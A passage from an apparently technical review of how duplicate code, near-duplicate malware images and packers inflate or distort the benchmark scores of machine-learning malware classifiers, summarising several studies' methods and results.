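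Ignoring files built with known packers, installers and similar tools does not solve the problem, because it also cuts the links between true copies. When Vitale and colleagues gave each such file its own cluster, TLSH's precision (the share of files that belong to the main family of their cluster) rose from 95.9% to 98.7%. But the rule covered 35,766 files, 45% of the data. Under it, two slightly different builds of a password stealer, both packed with UPX, would have counted as unrelated. It makes more sense to set aside the packer stub, the installer and known libraries, then compare what remains.

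### Why "derivative" has no agreed test

Haq and Caballero note that whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer in every case, and that proving equivalence is feasible in practice only for small pieces of code. Even a perfect test of equivalence would miss most derivatives, because people usually fork a program to change what it does.

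Similarity is easier to measure than derivation, but it has no natural cut-off. One could call a program a derivative if half its functions match another's, but two programs can have that many functions in common because one copied the other or because both use the same libraries. Derivation depends on how a program was written, and the finished file may not preserve that information. The source history would often settle the question, but it is rarely public for commercial software and malware. Programs can also have several ancestors. If a program takes its network code from A and its encryption from B, a rule that puts it in the same set as both also puts A and B in the same set, although neither derives from the other.

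Benchmark authors therefore use proxies.

| Work | What it treats as the same | What can still cross the divide |
|---|---|---|
| Kurlandski and colleagues | Files with identical decompiled code | Versions with any change to the code |
| EMBER2024 | Files of the same week within TLSH distance 30 | Near-duplicates from different weeks |
| Larson and Leach | Files whose images have nearly the same fingerprint | Relatives that look different as images |
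| Basciano and colleagues, malware | Files with identical executable sections | New versions and strains of the same malware |
| Basciano and colleagues, benign files | Files from one software component | Forks listed as separate components |

Splitting by component keeps copies of a program on the same side only if the researcher has given them the same component name. Basciano and colleagues' benign files include programs from both Cygwin and MSYS2, two collections of Unix tools for Windows. MSYS2's core library is a fork of Cygwin's, and both collections offer the search tool grep, built from largely the same source. If the two copies of grep have different component names, one could end up in the training data and the other in the test data.

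## Copies that file hashes miss

A dataset can have no duplicate file hashes and still contain the same code tens of thousands of times. Two studies from 2026 counted these copies and retrained classifiers without them. Kurlandski and colleagues, presenting at the NDSS security conference in February, compared Windows programs by their code. Larson and Leach, in an October study, compared the images that some malware classifiers receive instead of the files themselves.

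### Identical code in SOREL-20M

Kurlandski and colleagues began with more than ten million Windows files from SOREL-20M, BODMAS and Assemblage, an automatically built collection of programs. They kept files for 32-bit x86 processors and dropped those that a packer-detection tool recognised as compressed or encrypted. The resulting dataset had just under two million files, including 49,000 from a Windows 10 machine. SOREL-20M supplied 1.9 million, all malware, and Assemblage supplied 31,000.

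They then hashed each file's code and counted the code species. The 1.9 million malware files contained 720,000 species, so about 62% of the files were surplus copies. The most common species made up just over 4% of the files (roughly 80,000), and the ten most common made up just under 20%. Of the benign files from Assemblage, 95% were singletons, meaning no other file had the same code.

In a random split, species this large almost always have files in both the training and test sets. The ten most common would give about a fifth of the malicious test files a copy in training, while few benign test files would have one. By the mixture formula, these copies inflate the true positive rate and leave the false positive rate nearly unchanged. Shared packer stubs are unlikely to explain much of the repetition, because Kurlandski and colleagues had already removed the packed files. However, some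 of the largest species could be installers with different payloads.

### Scores with and without the copies

To measure how the copies affect scores, Kurlandski and colleagues trained MalConvGCT, a successor to MalConv, on the first million bytes of each file, once with the copies left in and once with a single file for each distinct decompiled program. They ran three tasks. Detection used equal numbers of malicious and benign files, and every test file was newer than the training files. Family classification covered 522 families, and behaviour tagging assigned each malicious file any of 50 labels for what it does. The family names and behaviour labels came from antivirus reports, and both of these tasks used random splits.

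| Task | Measure | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Detection | Accuracy | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Family classification | Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | 0.790 | 0.600 |
| Family classification | Balanced accuracy | 0.592 | 0.407 |
| Behaviour tagging | Jaccard score | 0.678 | 0.322 |
| Behaviour tagging | Hamming loss (lower is better) | 0.018 | 0.033 |

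The MCC summarises right and wrong answers in one number, with 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The Jaccard score is the number of tags that appear in both the model's prediction and the reference labels, divided by the number that appear in either. If a file's true tags are "steals passwords" and "logs keystrokes", and the model predicts "steals passwords" and "encrypts files", the score is 1/3. Hamming loss is the share of individual yes-or-no tag decisions that are wrong.

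Kurlandski and colleagues give the overestimate as up to 35.6%, which is the difference between the two Jaccard scores in percentage points. In relative terms, the score fell by more than half. The copies in this experiment may not have given the model identical inputs, because MalConvGCT also reads headers and data, which can differ between files with the same code. Near-copies were enough to produce the large differences in family classification and tagging.

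The scores after cleaning may still be too high. Of the 262,000 remaining files with family labels, 107,000 belonged to a single family, virlock. All of them had different decompiled code, but many were presumably variants of one another. Kurlandski and colleagues reduced the number of files from the most common families before training, then split the rest at random, so variants could still appear in both the training and test sets.

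### Why detection barely moved

Without the copies, the detector was already right on 97.0% of files, so recognizing every leaked file could add no more than three points to its accuracy on the leaked part of the test set. If a fifth of the test files had copies in training and the detector got all of them right, overall accuracy would rise from 97.0% to 97.6%, the same rise that Kurlandski and colleagues measured. The relative change in errors is larger, since the error rate was 2.4% with the copies and 3.0% without them, a quarter higher.

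Half of the test files were benign, and benign files rarely had copies, which also limited the leaked share. Splitting by date probably kept many copies of the same malware together, since files that circulate at the same time tend to fall on the same side of the cut-off. The files for family classification and behaviour tagging were all malware and were split at random, so copies could easily end up in both the training and test sets.

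Detection is also an easier task. A detector can flag a family it has not seen in training because the family resembles malware in general. To name the family, a model must distinguish it from 521 others, sometimes with only a handful of training examples, so a copy in the training data helps far more. These factors would all shift the results in the same direction, and the experiment cannot separate their effects because the detection task differs from the other two in both its classes and its split.

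Detection scores may also partly reflect where the files came from. Nearly all the malware in the collection came from SOREL-20M, while the benign files came mainly from Assemblage and a Windows machine. Harang and Rudd zeroed the machine type and the subsystem in the header of every malicious file they released in SOREL-20M. If those zeros were still there during training, a model that reads raw bytes from the start of the file could have used them to recognise malware, even if all copies had been removed.

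However, another of Kurlandski and colleagues' models reached 97.3% accuracy on the cleaned data without the header, using only the executable sections. The code itself may still differ by source, for example because the programs in Assemblage were built with different compilers from the malware.

Kurlandski and colleagues give training and test sizes only for the cleaned data: 25,000 and 8,000 files for detection, 49,000 and 13,000 for family classification, and 13,000 and 3,000 for tagging. If the uncleaned sets were larger, some of the difference in scores could come from the amount of training data. Cleaning could also have changed the tasks. They dropped families with fewer than ten files, so a family of 40 copies of one program would be kept before cleaning and dropped after it. The fall in MCC from 0.790 to 0.600 therefore measures the combined effect of removing leakage and changing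 the dataset.

### Near-copies among malware images

Larson and Leach controlled for training-set size, though with a different kind of model. Some researchers turn a program into an image, called a byteplot, by reading each byte as a shade of grey and wrapping the bytes into rows. An image-recognition network then sorts the images, usually by malware family. Papers on the standard benchmarks report accuracies of 97 to 99%.

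Larson and Leach audited ten of these benchmarks. They hashed the decoded pixels of every image, so that images with identical pixels matched even if their files were compressed differently. To find near-duplicates, they computed a perceptual hash (pHash), a 64-bit fingerprint that is similar for images that look similar. Two images counted as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most four bits. They then merged linked pairs into groups and counted a test image as leaked if its group also contained a training image.

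One of Larson and Leach's two checks on the four-bit threshold was to measure the share of matching pairs that had different labels. Such a pair is either a false match or a labelling error, so this share is an upper limit on false matches. It was at most 0.15% on five of the seven benchmarks that they later used for training, compared with 50 to 99% for random pairs. On Malimg it was 18.7% and on MalNet-Tiny 10.5%. They attribute these higher shares to the labels, because the shares were already 20.1% and 7.7% among images with identical fingerprints. That explains the Malimg result, where all the conflicting pairs lie in one group of 906 images with two family names. On MalNet-Tiny the share rose by almost three points as the threshold widened, so a few of the matches there may be false.

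The second check compared the files behind the images. In MOTIF, pairs whose fingerprints differed in one to four bits had a median TLSH distance of 4, nearly as low as for pairs with identical fingerprints. The four-bit rule therefore matched files with nearly identical bytes.

The audit found extensive leakage in splits that other researchers have used as published. MalNet-Image, the large collection from which MalNet-Tiny comes, includes only one app per file hash, and Larson and Leach confirmed that no file hash appeared on both sides of the split. Even so, 14.9% of MalNet-Tiny's test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image, and 36.2% were either identical or near-duplicates. In MaleVis, a collection of images of Windows malware, only 5.1% of test images had an exact copy in training, but 38.3% had the same fingerprint as a training image and 50.6% had a fingerprint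 within four bits of a training image's. The corresponding rates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of ordinary photographs, are 3.3% and 10%.

Comparing images can still miss copies whose bytes have changed throughout. The AndroDex benchmark contains Android apps before and after obfuscation, which rewrites a program's code without changing its behaviour. No image of an original app is pixel-identical to an image of an obfuscated one, so a hash of the pixels finds no match between them. When Larson and Leach trained on the originals and tested on the obfuscated versions, detection accuracy fell from 92.76% to 79.17%, still far above chance. The obfuscated versions therefore keep enough of the originals for a model to use.

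### Retraining without the overlap

Seven of the benchmarks were small enough for repeated training. Larson and Leach prepared three splits of each:

- *naive*, a random 80/20 split of all the images, with the classes in proportion;
- *dedup*, in which they kept one image from each group of near-duplicates before splitting;
- *ctrl*, which has the same test images and the same number of training images as *dedup*, but draws the training images at random from everything outside the test set, copies included.

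They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and measured the share of test images that it classified correctly.

| Benchmark | Task | Leaked share of test images | *naive* accuracy (%) | *dedup* accuracy (%) | Drop in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | Family | Not measured | 63.43 | 52.91 | 10.52 ± 2.23 |
| MalNet-Tiny | Malware type | 36.2% (published split) | 78.73 | 70.28 | 8.44 ± 1.93 |
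| MaleVis | Family | 50.6% (published split) | 96.40 | 90.28 | 6.12 ± 2.45 |
| Virus-MNIST | Cluster | Not measured | 92.30 | 87.05 | 5.25 ± 2.03 |
| AndroDex | Detection | 44.3% (random split) | 96.31 | 92.66 | 3.65 ± 1.00 |
| Dumpware10 | Family | 14.6% (published split) | 97.98 | 96.69 | 1.30 ± 1.44 |
| Malimg | Family | 33% (random split) | 99.61 | 99.11 | 0.49 ± 0.57 |

Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five benchmarks, and the drops on Dumpware10 and Malimg were within the margin of error. Two other networks, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, lost similar amounts on the same splits. The result is weakest for AndroDex, the only detection task of the seven, where the drop for ResNet-50 became clear only after ten training runs and the intervals for the other two networks still included zero. The classes of Virus-MNIST are groups that a clustering algorithm found in the bytes,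 so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a network recognises malware families.

Larson and Leach describe Malimg and Dumpware10 as the two benchmarks with little or no leakage, but their own audit found 33% leakage in Malimg. The ease of the task better explains the small drop on Malimg, since gradient-boosted trees given only a 32×32-pixel thumbnail reached 98.4%.

A poorly trained network could have produced misleading drops in accuracy, so Larson and Leach compared their *naive* accuracies with published results. Their accuracies were higher on Malimg, Dumpware10 and Virus-MNIST. On MaleVis, their accuracy was within half a percentage point of the published figure when they excluded the same class as the dataset's creators.

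Removing copies also changes the mix of the test set. In one run on MaleVis, the class for legitimate software grew from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test images because the malware families had more copies. In Malimg, three families had so few distinct images that none of their images reached the test set. Accuracy over all images is sensitive to such shifts. F1 averaged over the classes and balanced accuracy give every class equal weight, and both fell on the same five benchmarks. Averaged F1 fell by 15 points on Virus-MNIST, 11 on MOTIF and 6.5 on MalNet-Tiny.

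How far accuracy drops also depends on what counts as a copy. Larson and Leach rebuilt the MaleVis splits with four thresholds. Accuracy fell by 3.67 points when they grouped only images with identical fingerprints, and by 5.87, 6.12 and 7.34 points when they allowed two, four and eight differing bits. The measured inflation did not level off at any of these thresholds.

### Checking the mixture formula

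MalNet-Tiny allows a check of the mixture formula. On every benchmark, the network classified between 94.1% and 100% of the leaked images correctly. If 36.2% of the test images are leaked, and a and c are the accuracies on leaked and clean images, then

0.362 × a + 0.638 × c = 78.73%.

The accuracy on clean images is 66.7% with a = 100% and 70.0% with a = 94.1%. Larson and Leach measured 70.28% on the deduplicated split, just above this range.

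The match is only approximate, because the 36.2% comes from the published split and the 78.73% from a random one. The published split uses 70% of the images for training and the random one 80%, so the leaked share in the random split was probably somewhat higher. If that share was 40%, the formula would give 65 to 68%. The deduplicated test set also differs from the clean part of the random test set, since it includes one image from each group of copies, and the network that classified it was trained on different data.

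Larson and Leach also compared leaked and clean images within a single *naive* run, so the model and its training data were the same for both. After they reweighted the clean images to match the family mix of the leaked ones, the network was less accurate on clean images by 32.9 points in MOTIF, 20.8 in MalNet-Tiny, 14.4 in Virus-MNIST and 4.8 in AndroDex. The gap in MaleVis was 20.4 points, with a margin of error of ±12.9. The gaps in Malimg and Dumpware10 were within the margin of error.

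They repeated the comparison on MalNet-Tiny's published split and found a gap of 21.96 points. The leaked share of 36.2% comes from the same split, so multiplying the two, which gives 7.9 points, is a fair estimate of how much the copies add to a score on that split.

### Ruling out the smaller training set

Removing copies cut MaleVis by 58% and left 4,757 images for training, so the lower score could in principle come from having fewer examples. Comparison with the *ctrl* split can't show whether it does. The *ctrl* training set contains fewer distinct images than the deduplicated one, which should lower the score, but it can also contain copies of the test images, which should raise it.

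Larson and Leach therefore ran a further experiment in which they kept the deduplicated test set and discarded all other images from the groups in it. They built two kinds of training set from the remaining images, one with a single image per group and one with randomly drawn images and their copies. They trained ResNet-50 on both kinds at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the size of the deduplicated training set.

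The sets with copies were not significantly better at any size. At full size they were worse by 4.7 points on MaleVis and by 2.2 on both MalNet-Tiny and MOTIF. Larson and Leach also trained on all the remaining images, a pool with the same groups as the deduplicated training set but 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images. On MaleVis, the network reached 90.64% with the full pool and 90.25% with one image per group, compared with 96.40% on the random split. Putting the training copies back did not restore the lost accuracy, so the drop came from the test images that had copies in training.

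This makes it less likely that a larger training set explains Kurlandski and colleagues' scores from uncleaned data, if the extra files were mostly copies. The evidence is indirect because MalConvGCT is trained from scratch on raw bytes, while Larson and Leach's networks were pretrained on ordinary photographs.

### The same files as images and as feature vectors

The benchmarks differ in their programs, labels and images. Larson and Leach used MOTIF, which provides the malware files and their EMBER features, to isolate the effect of the representation. They trained on both representations of the same 2,964 files, with the same training and test split.

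Removing near-duplicates did not reduce accuracy on the feature vectors, but it reduced accuracy on the images by 10.52 points. The images also contained many more near-duplicates. The two duplication rates are not strictly comparable, because pHash applies only to images and similarity between vectors needs a different measure, but this does not affect the difference in accuracy loss. The images were also the poorer input. ResNet-50 identified the correct family for 63.63% of the files from the images, compared with 73.93% for gradient-boosted trees on the EMBER features.

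MOTIF's files were disarmed in the same way as SOREL-20M's. When Larson and Leach restored the zeroed header fields and retrained, accuracy on the images fell only from 63.63% to 63.55%. The zeros could not have helped tell families apart, because every file in MOTIF had them.

Larson and Leach also split MOTIF by date. They trained on malware that appeared by January 2020 and tested on 299 files from 53 families that appeared between February 2020 and May 2021. Only 2.3% of these test images had a near-duplicate in training, compared with 17.4 to 18.4% in random splits with the same number of files per family. Accuracy was 20.62% on the dated split and 45.37% on the random ones.

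The 25-point difference combines the effects of less leakage and newer malware. By the mixture formula, if 18% of the images in the random splits were leaked and the network got all of them right, its accuracy on the others would have been about 33%, so leakage accounts for at most 12 of the 25 points. The other 13 or so must have another cause, most likely that the later malware was different. With 299 test files, each of these figures is uncertain by several points.

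A benchmark with few copies can still give a misleading score. Dumpware10 provides each file as images of four widths. Models averaged 96.84% when tested at the width they had trained on but 76.31% at the other widths, although the files' bytes were the same. Comparing random and deduplicated splits does not reveal this drop, because both use images of one width.

### Android detection, where the effect was small

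*On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, came to a milder conclusion. It examined collections whose makers had already removed repeated APK files. In the Drebin collection of 5,560 malicious apps, 40% had the same bytecode file as at least one other app. In RmvDroid, a collection of malware from Google Play, only 2.6% did. The rates were higher when apps were matched by their sequence of instructions (at least 30% in every collection) or of calls to Android functions (at least 40%).

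Zhao and colleagues then trained support vector machine classifiers on the features of the DREBIN detector. For each collection, they built one dataset without duplicates and a randomly drawn one of the same size with duplicates, then added an equal number of benign apps to both. In ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, the datasets with duplicates nearly always scored higher, but precision, recall and F1 differed by at most 1.3 points. They called the effect marginal and its cause unclear.

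Part of the reason is that removing apps with identical bytecode, instructions or calls left many apps with identical feature vectors. After repeated bytecode was removed from Drebin, 27% of the malware vectors were still duplicates, compared with 57% in the dataset that kept the copies. In RmvDroid the corresponding figures were 16% and 18%, so the two datasets were too similar to produce very different scores. Across all the collections and matching rules, 5% to 27% of the vectors in the supposedly duplicate-free datasets were duplicates.

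Recall also had little room to rise, as with Kurlandski and colleagues' detector. When Zhao and colleagues matched Drebin apps by their calls, 12% of the vectors in one dataset were duplicates, compared with 44% in the other. Recall rose from 93.9% to 95.1%. Even if the classifier had caught every duplicate, the extra 32 points of duplication could have raised recall by only about 2 points. The observed rise of 1.2 points is therefore small, but more than half of what was possible.

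Zhao and colleagues' second experiment measured how duplicates affect training. They replaced part of the training malware with copies of other apps and tested on apps that were all different from one another. The support vector machine's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. A decision tree lost up to 2.5 points, probably because the copies replaced more varied malware. These results resemble Larson and Leach's finding that extra copies in the training set bring no benefit. The experiment is a weak test of leakage, though, because Zhao and colleagues say some of the test apps may still have had copies in the training set.

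Duplicates mattered much more when Zhao and colleagues used an algorithm to group malware by family without labels. On the AMD collection, a score for how well the groups matched the true families was 93 without repeated call sequences and 73 with them. On Drebin, grouping was better with repeated bytecode, scoring 76 compared with 68 without it. The copies affect the groups by changing which apps the algorithm treats as typical. Leakage cannot be the cause, because this kind of grouping has no training and test sets.

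Larson and Leach attribute the contrast with their own results to the representation, since they too saw no loss on MOTIF's feature vectors. They describe Zhao and colleagues as having removed duplicates from the extracted features, which is not quite right because duplicate vectors remained. Their explanation also omits the difference in task. Zhao and colleagues measured detection, with scores above 93%, whereas the largest drops on images came from sorting malware into families and types, where accuracy was below 80% and copies could raise it more. However, the score on MOTIF's feature vectors was also low, at 73.93%, and still did not drop, so the representation does seem to matter in its own right.

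Copies can also affect feature-based Android detection. Liu and colleagues found that a significant share of the test apps can have a representation identical or nearly identical to that of a training app. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) uses a wider definition of a duplicate than Zhao and colleagues did. The researchers picked apps at random, one at a time, and removed every other app within a set distance of each. This removed almost half of the malware but far fewer of the benign apps. Most of the removed malware came from pairs, and only about 2% of the groups had more than ten duplicates. Most of the detectors scored lower on the filtered test set.

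## Testing on packers absent from training

Test files can still share code with training files after every copy of a training program is removed from the test set, because unrelated programs share a stub if the same packer has processed them. Kurlandski and colleagues dropped packed files before they counted copies, so their experiments could not measure what a detector gains from recognising packers. A researcher can measure this with a withheld-packer test, training on files from several packers and testing on files from one that was left out.

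### Why a packer's files form a group

*Generic Unpacking of Self-modifying, Aggressive, Packed Binary Programs* (2009) explains that a packer usually has its own stub, because the stub has to undo that packer's compression or encryption. Stubs vary so little that a short run of bytes can often identify them. *An Efficient Multi-Step Framework for Malware Packing Identification* (2022) identifies packers by searching the section where execution begins for any of 4,200 known byte patterns. The patterns come from the tool PEiD, which fails on about 30% of packed files, according to a figure Aghakhani and colleagues cite.

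Packers also arrange their files in a characteristic way. Files packed with MPRESS start execution in the second section, which is named .MPRESS2, and files packed with Obsidium start execution in a section whose entropy is always close to 8. Packers also differ in which parts of the original program they keep. UPX, for example, keeps one imported function from each library the program uses.

These regularities can help a detector even when a packer appears equally often in both classes, because the detector can learn what malware looks like after that packer has processed it. What it learns may not apply to other packers. A random split does not test this, because it puts files from every common packer in both the training and test sets.

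### The programs and the packers

Aghakhani and colleagues presented the founding study of this problem at the NDSS security conference in 2020. They took Windows programs seen in 2017 from a security vendor and from EMBER, and discarded 4,113 on which the vendor, EMBER and VirusTotal disagreed. Further filtering left 50,724 programs, which they call the wild dataset: 33,681 packed malicious, 12,647 packed benign and 4,396 unpacked benign.

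The researchers made packed copies of these programs to form the lab dataset, so they knew for certain which packer had produced each file. The nine existing packers produced 290,721 of the 341,444 files, and the researchers' own packer produced the rest. They compared the behaviour of the packed files with that of the originals, and 94.56% matched.

Two features of the lab dataset affect how to read the results. None of the nine packers could pack every program (Petite, for example, failed on most programs with a graphical interface), so each packer's files contain a different mix of programs. PECompact produced 5,610 benign files and 28,346 malicious ones, while MPRESS produced about 11,000 of each. Most lab files also have two layers of packing, because all the malware and 74% of the benign programs were already packed when they were collected.

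Most of the experiments tested detection. The classifier was a random forest with 56,543 features, covering headers, sections, imports, strings, the Rich header, and runs of bytes and of instructions. Support vector machines and neural networks, including MalConv, gave similar results. Unless noted otherwise, the researchers used equal numbers of benign and malicious files and averaged results over five random 70/30 splits.

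### When the packer gives the label away

Aghakhani and colleagues first trained a classifier on unpacked benign programs and packed malware from the wild dataset. On new files of the same two kinds, it flagged 2.64% of the benign files and missed 3.82% of the malware. But it flagged 23.40% of the packed benign programs. When they repeated the experiment with lab files, the classifier flagged 99.76% of the packed benign programs. That figure fell to 16.03% as they replaced the unpacked benign training files with packed ones.

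Including packed benign software does not solve the problem if the two classes use different packers. The packer classifier, trained on 107,471 files and tested on 46,059, easily told the nine packers apart, with precision and recall above 99.99%. The researchers ignored whether the files were malicious.

They then trained a classifier on benign files packed with four packers and malware packed with the other five. For the test they swapped the packers, so that the benign files were packed with the five previously used for malware and the malware with the four previously used for benign files. They repeated this for every way of dividing the nine packers into four and five. Accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the classifier had learned to label files by their packer and the swap reversed which packers went with which label.

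Real collections are less extreme but show the same tendency. In the wild dataset, signatures matched 9,448 files to 48 packers, and 13 of those packers appeared only in malware.

A larger test than the one with Themida and the Windows programs showed the same weakness in commercial products. For each packer, the researchers uploaded 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six products that rely on machine learning and static features. The products flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign files. For every product and packer, the share of malicious files flagged was within two percentage points of the benign share, so the verdicts on these files gave almost no information about which programs were malicious.

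### One packer at a time

If every file in a dataset was packed with the same packer, a classifier cannot use the packer to infer the label. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore trained and tested a separate classifier on each packer's files, which also gives a baseline for the withheld-packer test. These classifiers flagged 4 to 10% of benign files as malware and missed 3 to 9% of malware. Packing evidently preserved enough of the original programs for the classifiers to distinguish the two classes.

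Packers differed in which useful features they left in a file. A classifier using only the Rich header reached 89.03% accuracy on files packed with Themida, and another using only the imported functions reached 89.11% on files packed with UPX. Instruction sequences gave 89.01% on Petite but about 50% on Obsidium, tElock and Themida.

A high value of the same feature can indicate malware for one packer and benign software for another. For eight of the nine packers, the most informative header field was the size of the program's initialised data. Malware had more initialised data than benign software when the packer was kkrunchy, Obsidium, PECompact, tElock or Themida, and less when it was MPRESS, PELock or Petite, so a rule learned from the first five would be backwards for the other three.

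An entropy cut-off that works for one packer can also fail on another. In files packed with MPRESS, the section where execution begins has an average entropy of 6.16 for benign programs and 5.77 for malware, so a low value is a weak sign of malware. A detector that flagged files below a cut-off near 6 would classify all files packed with Obsidium as benign, including malware.

### Withholding each packer in turn

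In the withheld-packer test, the researchers trained on 5,235 benign and 5,235 malicious files from each of eight packers and tested on the same numbers from the ninth. They did this nine times, then repeated the test without the byte n-grams.

| Packer | Benign files flagged, trained on this packer only | Benign files flagged, packer withheld | Malware missed, packer withheld | Benign files flagged, packer withheld, no byte n-grams |
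|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | 3.54% | 5.16% | 4.47% | 12.45% |
| MPRESS | 8.10% | 5.43% | 4.53% | 28.65% |
| Themida | 6.45% | 6.21% | 3.29% | 21.28% |
| PELock | 7.21% | 7.30% | 3.74% | 26.06% |
| UPX | 3.95% | 11.21% | 4.34% | 17.52% |
| Obsidium | 5.53% | 17.42% | 3.32% | 70.09% |
| tElock | 6.06% | 43.65% | 2.02% | 73.98% |
| PECompact | 9.93% | 47.49% | 2.14% | 42.75% |
| kkrunchy | 9.38% | 83.06% | 2.50% | 55.97% |

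Six of the nine packers gave false positive rates of 5 to 17%. For three of these six, Themida, MPRESS and PELock, the classifier did about as well as one trained on that packer, or better. For the other three of the nine, it flagged between 44% and 83% of benign files. The average across all nine, about 25%, does not represent any of them well.

The loss in performance came entirely from false positives. With kkrunchy withheld from training, the classifier still caught 97.5% of the malware, so a study that reported only detection rates would have counted this as a success. F1 obscures the failure almost as much. It was 0.70 for kkrunchy, only slightly above the 0.67 obtained by flagging every file in a balanced test set.

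These error rates are measured at a single threshold. Some of the lost accuracy may come from a shift in the scores, and a higher threshold for kkrunchy would then recover part of it. But choosing that threshold requires labelled files from the packer, which a defender facing a new packer doesn't have.

### Where the good results came from

Aghakhani and colleagues found that the most important features in each of these nine classifiers were byte patterns from the headers of .CAB archives, Microsoft-format compressed files that some programs include in their resources. In the wild dataset, 6,717 benign programs and 1,269 malicious ones had these patterns. Most packers leave these headers readable, so repacking increased the imbalance, to 28,765 benign and 2,428 malicious programs in the lab dataset.

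The classifier had thus learned that a .CAB header suggests a benign program. This association held for a withheld packer as long as that packer's files contained such headers in the usual proportions, and it has little to do with how the programs behave when run.

The three failures have two different causes. kkrunchy strips the version information stored among a program's resources. Other packers usually keep it, and it had become an important clue when kkrunchy was the withheld packer. The PECompact and tElock failures arose from which programs those packers could process. PECompact packed only 1,095 benign programs with .CAB headers, and tElock packed only 181, compared with 444 malicious ones. Among programs packed with tElock, .CAB headers were therefore more common in malware, although the classifier had learned to treat them as a sign of a benign program. Two of the three worst results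 reflect the mix of programs at least as much as an unfamiliar stub.

Leaving out the byte n-grams raised the false positive rate for seven of the nine packers. With Obsidium withheld, it rose from 17.42% to 70.09%. Only PECompact and kkrunchy improved, and both remained above 40%. So the remaining features transferred even less well than the .CAB headers did. Since each program went through several packers, the test files could also contain programs from the training set, which may have made the better results too optimistic.

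### Between the laboratory and the wild

All nine packers are publicly available, whereas malware authors often write their own. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore also trained on each of the two datasets and tested on the other.

A classifier trained on the wild dataset and tested on each lab packer missed almost no malware, but it flagged at least 43% of the benign files, and all of them for kkrunchy. A second classifier that used only the Rich header did much better on the five packers that always preserve it, with false positive rates between 8% and 32%, but it flagged practically every benign file from the other four. The first classifier could have used the Rich header too, but other features separated the wild training files better. Those features lost their value once files had gone through a new packer, and no one could have learned from the training data which features would survive.

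In the opposite direction, a classifier trained on lab files flagged 7.27% of the packed benign programs in the wild dataset and missed 41.84% of the malware. This result is more worrying for a defender, and it reverses the pattern of the withheld-packer test, where nearly all the errors were false alarms. A classifier therefore can't be relied on to raise a false alarm when it encounters a new packer, and may miss malware instead.

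However, the 41.84% figure reflects several changes at once. Some of the wild files came from packers in the lab set, such as MPRESS and PECompact, so not every test packer was new. The lab files also had a layer of packing that the wild files lacked. The lab files were repacked copies of the wild programs, which should have made the test easier if anything.

### A packer that leaves almost nothing

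The tenth packer, AES-Encrypter, was a deliberate worst case. It encrypts the whole program with a random key and appends the result to a small program that decrypts and runs it. The files it makes differ only in their encrypted data.

Aghakhani and colleagues trained on 23,858 of these files and tested on 10,226, with each set half benign. Accuracy was 72.67%, although the files contained nothing readable about the programs. The classifier was using file size and entropy. Benign programs in the wild dataset tended to be larger. Encryption preserves that difference, and a larger encrypted part raises the entropy of the whole file.

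Without those two features, accuracy fell to 56.85%. It stayed above 50% because the researchers had selected the byte patterns and strings from a dataset with more malware than benign files, which favoured patterns common in malware. When they repeated the selection on a balanced set of AES-Encrypter files, accuracy was 50%.

A static detector can score more than 20 points above chance on a packer that hides the program completely, simply because of how the detector's designers collected the data. Testing on a withheld packer would not expose the detector's use of file size, because most packers preserve file size to some degree.

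### Image classifiers and new packers

Two studies from 2026 repeated the cross-packer test with neural networks that classify images of files. Kalapala and Zhang (2026), in *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, trained a detector on images of Windows programs. Adding packed benign files to the training data at first helped the detector recognize benign files, but adding more made its performance unstable. The detector worked well only on packers in the training data and collapsed on others. A random forest had worked on six of nine withheld packers, so the collapse may be partly due to the input. A random forest can check for an exact byte pattern anywhere in a file, while a network given a shrunken image has mainly texture and layout to use.

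*Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rietveldt, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows how much the results depend on which packer was absent from training. The task was mainly family classification, with 12 malware families and two benign classes. The 19,735 files were synthetic imitations of malware with the harmful code removed. Rietveldt trained one network on unpacked files and one on each of 11 packer settings, then tested every network on every setting. Rietveldt split the data by the hash of the unpacked file, so no test program had appeared in training under another packer.

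The table gives the F1 score averaged over classes for some of these combinations. XOR here is a simple encryption with a random key.

| Trained on | Unpacked | XOR | UPX, default | UPX, LZMA compression | MPRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| XOR | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| UPX, default | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| UPX, LZMA compression | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
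| MPRESS | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The XOR tool encrypts only the code section and leaves the rest of the file in place, so a network trained on its output also recognises unpacked files. UPX and MPRESS rebuild the whole file, and networks trained on other layouts score close to zero on their output. Results between the two UPX settings fall in between. Changing one compression option cut F1 from 0.95 to 0.34, which is still far better than the score on an unrelated packer. A researcher who withholds UPX should therefore withhold all its settings, because training on files made with one helps a model on files made with another.

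Rietveldt also covered parts of the images with noise to see which of them the networks used. Covering the encrypted code section lowered F1 to between 0.88 and 0.95 when the XOR tool used the same key for every file, but only to 0.98 when the key was random. With a fixed key, identical code produces identical encrypted bytes, so encryption alone does not prevent a model from recognising a repeated program.

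The samples are synthetic and the network classified the unpacked ones perfectly, so the high scores are probably better than the networks would achieve on real malware. The near-zero scores are more informative, because the networks failed even on such uniform data.

### Detecting packing is a different matter

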